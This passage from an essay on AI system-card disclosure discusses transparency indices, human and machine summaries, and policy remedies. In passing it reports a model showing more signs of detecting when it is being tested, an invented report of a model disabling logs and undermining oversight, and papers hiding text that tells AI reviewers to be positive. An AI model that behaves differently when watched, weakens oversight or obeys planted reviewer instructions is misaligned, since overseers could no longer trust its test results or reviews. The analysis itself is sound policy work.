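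Paying people to read a card for an hour shows what they can learn from it, but few customers will spend that hour unpaid. A second survey could question recent buyers without giving them anything to read. A developer with a clear card could fail this survey because nobody had opened the card. Failing would give the developer a reason to put its worst findings in the sales contract or on the screen where customers choose a model.

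Willis doesn't expect understanding to solve every problem, and would keep direct product rules for harms to people outside the sale. A buyer could answer every question about the disabled logs correctly and still choose the model because it was cheaper.

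## Third-party summaries by people and by machines

Few customers will spend an hour reading a system card, but many will read a three-minute summary of one. In a *third-party summary*, someone other than the discloser digests, scores or compares disclosures. Suppose one specialist finds the table on page 171 of the invented report, looks up the limit in the company's policy, and publishes "7 failures in 100, limit 10". Ten thousand people can then learn the result without opening the report, so its complexity no longer confuses them.

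The number game used earlier to explain unraveling illustrates how much this could reduce the reward for being unclear. Suppose half of the readers are naive and guess 5.5 whenever a report is complex, while the other half guess 2. A sender with a 2 who writes a complex report gets an average guess of 3.75, a gain of 1.75. If nine in ten readers of each kind rely on an accurate summary instead, the gain shrinks to 0.175, and even a little extra work to write the complex report would outweigh it. But a mistake in the summary would mislead nine readers in ten.

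### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT, is the most thorough public scoring of AI companies' disclosures. It scores 13 companies on 100 indicators, each worth one point. Of these, 34 concern what went into a model, such as data and computing power, 30 concern the model itself, including its risks, and 36 concern how people use it. Two researchers scored each company separately on every indicator and agreed 89 per cent of the time. They settled the remaining cases by discussion and then sent the companies their scores. The companies' clarifications and new disclosures raised the average score by nearly 10 points.

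The index's final average score was just under 41, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

Comparing companies can reveal an omission that readers of a single system card might miss. None of the 13 companies adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it reported. This overlap matters because a model that has already seen the questions will look more capable than it is. Twelve companies published tests of their models' capabilities, but only four tested for risks before release and published the results at the same time.

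The three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to other businesses. This fits Persson's argument that a company has reason to be clear when customers won't buy without understanding the product. But Amazon, which Wan and colleagues put in the same group, scored only 39.

### How much of the fall was real

The team announced the results under the headline *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (Stanford HAI, 2025). Much of the 17-point fall, however, came from changes in which companies the team scored. The four newcomers did badly: DeepSeek scored 32, Alibaba 26, and xAI and Midjourney 14 each, as Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) records. Without them, the 2025 average would have been

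(13 × 40.69 − 86) ÷ 9 = 49.2.

The newcomers therefore account for about 8.5 points of the fall, or half. The nine companies scored in both years lost only 5 or 6 points on average, and the remaining 3 or so points were lost because companies that had scored well in 2024 dropped out.

Even the 5 or 6 points reflect changes to the test as well as changes in behaviour. Of the 100 indicators, 9 stayed the same, 36 were altered and 55 were new. Some became stricter. A company could once get a point for describing its model's abilities as broadly as "text generation", but now it has to list the abilities it specifically trained for. Anthropic and Mistral also stopped preparing their own reports for the index, so the researchers had to search for the information themselves.

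Some companies did disclose less. AI21 Labs reported 1.2 trillion tokens of training data in 2024 but gave no figure in 2025. OpenAI stopped naming its computing supplier. Meta named the type of chip it had used but no longer said how many. These cases don't show how large the decline was across the industry. Individual scores also moved sharply in both directions, which the average doesn't show. IBM gained 31 points and Mistral lost 37.

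### Points for disclosure, not for clarity

The index measures whether a company has disclosed an item in enough detail, not whether anyone can find or understand it. The invented company would probably get a point for publishing its risk tests, because the seven failures are on page 171, and another for publishing its risk thresholds, because the limit is in its policy. It would get both points even if nobody had connected the failures to the limit. A company could raise its score by adding 50 pages that made its report harder to use.

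The index does, however, make disclosures clearer in one way. Wan and colleagues ask companies to answer each indicator in full instead of pointing to another document, and they supply a sample answer. IBM answered the question about risk tests with seven named categories and a score for each. Readers don't have to search a technical report for these answers, so the index works partly as a voluntary standard format.

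To measure understanding, the team could add a reader test like the one Willis proposes. The team could give people 20 minutes with a company's documents to find the answers to ten of the indicators, then publish the share of correct answers beside the company's score. This would show the difference between two companies with 80 points if readers found three of the ten answers for one and nine for the other.

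### What a summariser needs

Summarisers need information that companies can refuse to provide. In 2024, 74 per cent of the companies that the index team contacted agreed to submit reports, but in 2025 only 30 per cent (7 of 23) did. One company that declined said its team was too busy, and another didn't consider itself an AI developer. Companies that prepared their own reports scored about twice as high as those whose reports the researchers wrote. A low score can therefore mean that a company is more secretive or that it didn't help with the scoring, and readers can't easily tell which.

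Summarising disclosures also takes skill, because someone who doesn't know what "condition C" means will leave it out. The people best able to recognise its importance are often people AI companies want to hire, and those companies can pay far more than a university or a newsletter.

A summary is hard to sell because one buyer can pass it on to everyone else, so summarisers usually depend on grants, donations or free time. The 2025 index took its team a year. It covered each company's main model as of May 2025 but didn't appear until December, and the team doesn't seem to have published another by early December 2026. Anthropic replaced Claude Fable 5 after three months, so an index produced that slowly would often describe a model that customers had stopped using.

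Independence is difficult in a small field. Kevin Klyman, one of the index's main authors, began working at Google in October 2025. By then the team had finalised the scores, and a colleague reviewed his contributions. Another author, Percy Liang, co-founded an AI company that the index doesn't score. The team published these facts, so readers can allow for them. A summariser would have a stronger reason to be lenient if it relied on the scored companies for income or needed their permission to see the next set of records.

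### Trading cards and long reviews

Some summarisers work faster by covering less. In September 2026, after four companies released models in one week, the newsletter Free Systems tried to fit the most useful parts of each system card onto something the size of a Pokémon card. *Model cards...collect 'em all?* (Campsie, Hall and wisdom, 2026) describes collecting 22 model and system cards, which contain about 476,000 words, along with release pages and evaluation reports. Reading the 22 cards alone would take about 32 hours at 250 words a minute.

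The documents in the collection have little in common. Companies often ran different tests, and when two reported the same test, they might have used different tools or only some of the tasks. Some companies reported dozens of measurements and others a handful. xAI had published no extensive documentation for any Grok model before Grok 4.6. Campsie and colleagues also found that scores on several familiar tests had bunched near the top, where small differences mean little.

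Free Systems' *Model Cards* covers 28 models from nine laboratories. The card for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra condenses 28,000 words. It displays a capability rating of 99 most prominently, along with scores for individual tests, such as 99.9 on a test of interactive reasoning. A short description mentions that the model left substantial work unfinished in tests of business processes. A customer can read the card in under a minute and decide whether to read more. But a single rating encourages readers to rank models whose makers tested them under different conditions, the problem that led Free Systems to make the cards.

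Mowshowitz, the blogger who reviewed several of Anthropic's documents, does nearly the opposite. Campsie and colleagues call his reviews "often book-length" and treat the work involved as a sign of how difficult the documents have become. He adds interpretation that a table of scores can't provide. OpenAI reported in November that its new GPT-6.2 models had done about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, pointed out that GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of detecting when it was being tested. He expects such tests to become more misleading and the problem to become harder, so to him similar scores mean that OpenAI is losing ground. Someone else might interpret the scores more favourably, but a reader who saw only the scores wouldn't know that their meaning was open to dispute.

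Mowshowitz wrote that review on holiday, and less than two weeks later he was back at work and "still behind" (*AI #197*, Mowshowitz, 2026). Other people read system cards too, and one of them first pointed out the hidden restriction in the Fable 5 card. But if only a few people read each card closely, one person's illness or change of interests could noticeably reduce what the public learns. Companies also know who these readers are and what they usually look for.

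Critical reviews can discourage disclosure, because a company that publishes nothing gives reviewers nothing to criticise. Reviewers can reduce this effect by naming the rivals that haven't disclosed the same result. The index similarly gives no point to a company that doesn't disclose.

### Summaries by machines

Language models can read every card the day it appears, at almost no cost. But a short summary may leave out something important, such as the explanation of condition C, which a specialist needs and most readers don't. If a summary gave each subject space in proportion to its length in the card, it would hardly mention a danger that takes up one page in 240. A summary could also turn a limited finding into a general one, for example by shortening "left oversight intact in 93 of 100 tasks with safeguards off" to "preserves human oversight". Readers who haven't opened the original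 can't easily tell when a fluent summary has left out a condition.

The index team compared its own searches with those of an agent built on Anthropic's Claude 4, which looked for information about the six companies that hadn't submitted reports. On average, for each company, the agent missed information that people had found for 8 indicators and found more than people had for 13. It did best with facts scattered over many web pages and worst with facts that required a close reading of a few long documents. It also returned material that looked relevant but wasn't, so the researchers checked everything it found.

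That suggests using a model to find passages rather than to judge them. A model asked only to summarise the invented report might well repeat "within limits" from the page near the front. A reader would do better to give the model both the report and the policy, and ask for every result on loss of control, the limit that applies to it, and the page numbers of both. The reader could then check the row about disabled logging in a minute or two.

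Scoring disclosures by machine is also cheap. For less than $3 in total, Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025), in *AI Transparency Atlas*, had three language models vote on whether the public documents for 50 AI models covered each topic in detail, merely mentioned it or left it out. xAI's disclosures scored around 80 per cent, although the company scored 14 out of 100 in the Stanford-led index the same month. Both scores may be right by their own criteria. Mamirov and colleagues gave 45 per cent of the weight to safety tests and critical risks, while the index also covers training data, computing power and use in depth, and scored an earlier Grok model. xAI and its critics could each truthfully quote the score that suited them. Companies can therefore still choose a favourable measure under third-party scoring if they can choose the third party.

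Neither people nor machines can summarise what a document leaves out. If a company never ran a harder test, a summariser can at most notice that other companies did.

The model may also come from the company whose disclosures it summarises. A customer who wants to understand Anthropic's system card may well ask Claude, and the index team's agent used Claude to search for information about Anthropic. The team's results don't show that the agent favoured Anthropic, but the team didn't design its study to test for this. Bias could arise without the company intending it, since training a model on the company's explanations might make the model more likely to accept them. Someone could check for bias by giving the same card to models from three companies and comparing which results each puts first. Agreement would be reassuring but not conclusive, because the models could all have learned from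 similar text.

### Writing for machine readers

Companies can adapt their disclosures once they know that software reads them. Automated downloads of American companies' annual and quarterly reports rose from 360,861 in 2003 to about 165 million in 2016, according to NBER's *Corporate Reporting in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2020). Many investors' programs measured a report's tone by counting negative words.

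In 2011 the finance researchers Tim Loughran and Bill McDonald published a list of words that are negative in financial writing, and investors' software began to use it. In *How to Talk When a Machine is Listening*, Cao, Jiang and colleagues found that companies whose reports attracted many automated downloads then used fewer words from the list. These companies didn't make the same change to words that sound negative in ordinary English but weren't on the list, so it's unlikely that they simply had better news. The economists' explanation is that companies were adjusting their wording for the software, and they found further support for it after 2018, when a language model called BERT gave investors a new way to measure tone.

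Cao and colleagues also report that the change was larger at companies that needed to raise outside money and at those with less risk of being sued. Lawsuits therefore seem to restrain this behaviour somewhat. They warn that writing for machines can lead to manipulation, although it can also spread information better. A company that drops an ambiguous word may just be preventing a crude program from misreading it.

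An AI developer could go further than these companies, because it has language models of its own. Before releasing a system card, it could have several popular models summarise 50 drafts and publish the one with the most flattering summaries. Every sentence in that draft could be true, and nobody outside would see the other 49. In July 2025 the newspaper Nikkei found research papers that used a cruder method, hidden text telling AI reviewers to be positive. Such text is easy to find once someone looks for it, but readers of a system card couldn't detect that its wording had been picked from several accurate versions.

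Summarisers can make this harder by changing their models and questions without warning. They can also ask for counts instead of impressions, since rewording the text around a figure such as "7 of 100" doesn't change the figure.

### Complexity aimed at the summariser

When many readers rely on one third party to interpret a disclosure, a company may gain by confusing that third party even if it can't confuse all the readers. *Complicating to Persuade?* (Perez-Richet and Prady, 2012) models a certifier that examines a sender's report before deciding whether to approve something. If the certifier would reject without further evidence, the sender does best to simplify the report. If the certifier would approve, more complexity makes the certifier less selective, and under some conditions reports become more complex than they need to be.

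An example simpler than their model shows why. Suppose a certifier approves an AI model if it thinks the model is more likely than not to be safe. A clear report points to the right answer 90 per cent of the time, and a complex one only 60 per cent of the time. The certifier initially thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that the model is safe. If the evidence in a clear report is bad, that chance drops to 31 per cent and the certifier rejects the model. If the evidence in a complex report is equally bad, the chance is still

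(0.8 × 0.4) ÷ (0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6) = 73%,

so the certifier approves anyway.

| Chance of safety before reading | After a clear report | After a complex report |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | Approves if the evidence is good, rejects if it is bad | Approves either way |
| 30% | Approves if the evidence is good, rejects if it is bad | Rejects either way |

In the first row, the developer of a safe model also gains from complexity, because a clear report would carry a 10 per cent risk of mistaken rejection. Developers therefore write complex reports whether their models are safe or dangerous, as in Perez-Richet and Prady's model, and the certifier learns nothing from the complexity itself.

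Summarisers can choose how to treat unclear disclosures. A reviewer who mentions only clear problems in effect approves everything else, which gives companies a reason to make problems unclear. The index withholds a point until a company has disclosed enough, so companies have a reason to explain themselves. A reviewer could do the same for clarity by writing "not shown" beside any safety claim that a competent reader can't follow in, say, an hour.

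However, "not shown" shouldn't be read as "unsafe". In a related 2023 model by Asriyan and colleagues, the designer of a product chooses both its quality and how hard it is to understand, and complex products aren't necessarily bad. A careful developer with a difficult subject would sometimes get the same mark as an evasive one, and would need a chance to explain before the reviewer published.

### Money, machine-readable filing and underlying data

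Lawmakers could pay for summaries, make companies file their disclosures in a form that software can read, or give summarisers a right to the data behind a report.

| Policy | What it would improve | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Public funding for summarisers | More people could read each card, and read it sooner | The funder might favour some companies; summarisers would still see only what companies publish |
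| Machine-readable filing | Anyone could compare companies cheaply and spot empty fields | Companies could still choose favourable tests; the fields could go out of date |
| A right to underlying data | Summarisers could check figures and calculate new ones | The data could expose secrets or dangerous material; few people could use it |

A levy on the companies could pay for the summaries without letting any company choose its reviewer. At 0.01 per cent of revenue, it would raise $50,000 a year from a company with $500 million in revenue and $5 million from one with $50 billion. An independent body would have to distribute the money, ideally to several groups that disagree with one another, so that the public no longer depended on one blogger being available. Government money can also put pressure on reviewers, since a government may be a customer of the companies or want them to beat foreign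 rivals.

Machine-readable filing would probably be the cheapest of the three. Mamirov and colleagues found that 100 model cards on Hugging Face used 97 different section names for information about use, which makes automatic comparison very difficult. They propose 20 to 30 essential fields that every developer of a high-impact model would publish in a common data format. In 2009, the United States began phasing in a requirement that companies file their accounts in such a format. Companies may create their own labels for items that the standard list doesn't cover, which makes those items harder to compare. A law for AI should therefore restrict custom labels or require an explanation of each.

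Summarisers would need a right to the underlying data to find anything the company had left out of its 240-page report. Suppose the records of the hundred tasks show that all seven failures occurred in the 20 longest. The failure rate for long tasks would then be 35 per cent, which matters more than the overall 7 per cent to a customer who plans to give the model a week's work at a time.

The full records might contain working attacks or customers' private information, so lawmakers could hardly require companies to publish all of them. They could instead let anyone see a list of tasks with their lengths and outcomes, and let only vetted researchers see what the model did. The EU's Digital Services Act already lets vetted researchers request data from very large online platforms. A similar right for AI would need a deadline, because records that arrive six months after a release may describe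 a model the company has replaced. It would also need to bar the company from vetoing the researchers' findings, though the company could ask an outside body to remove a dangerous detail.
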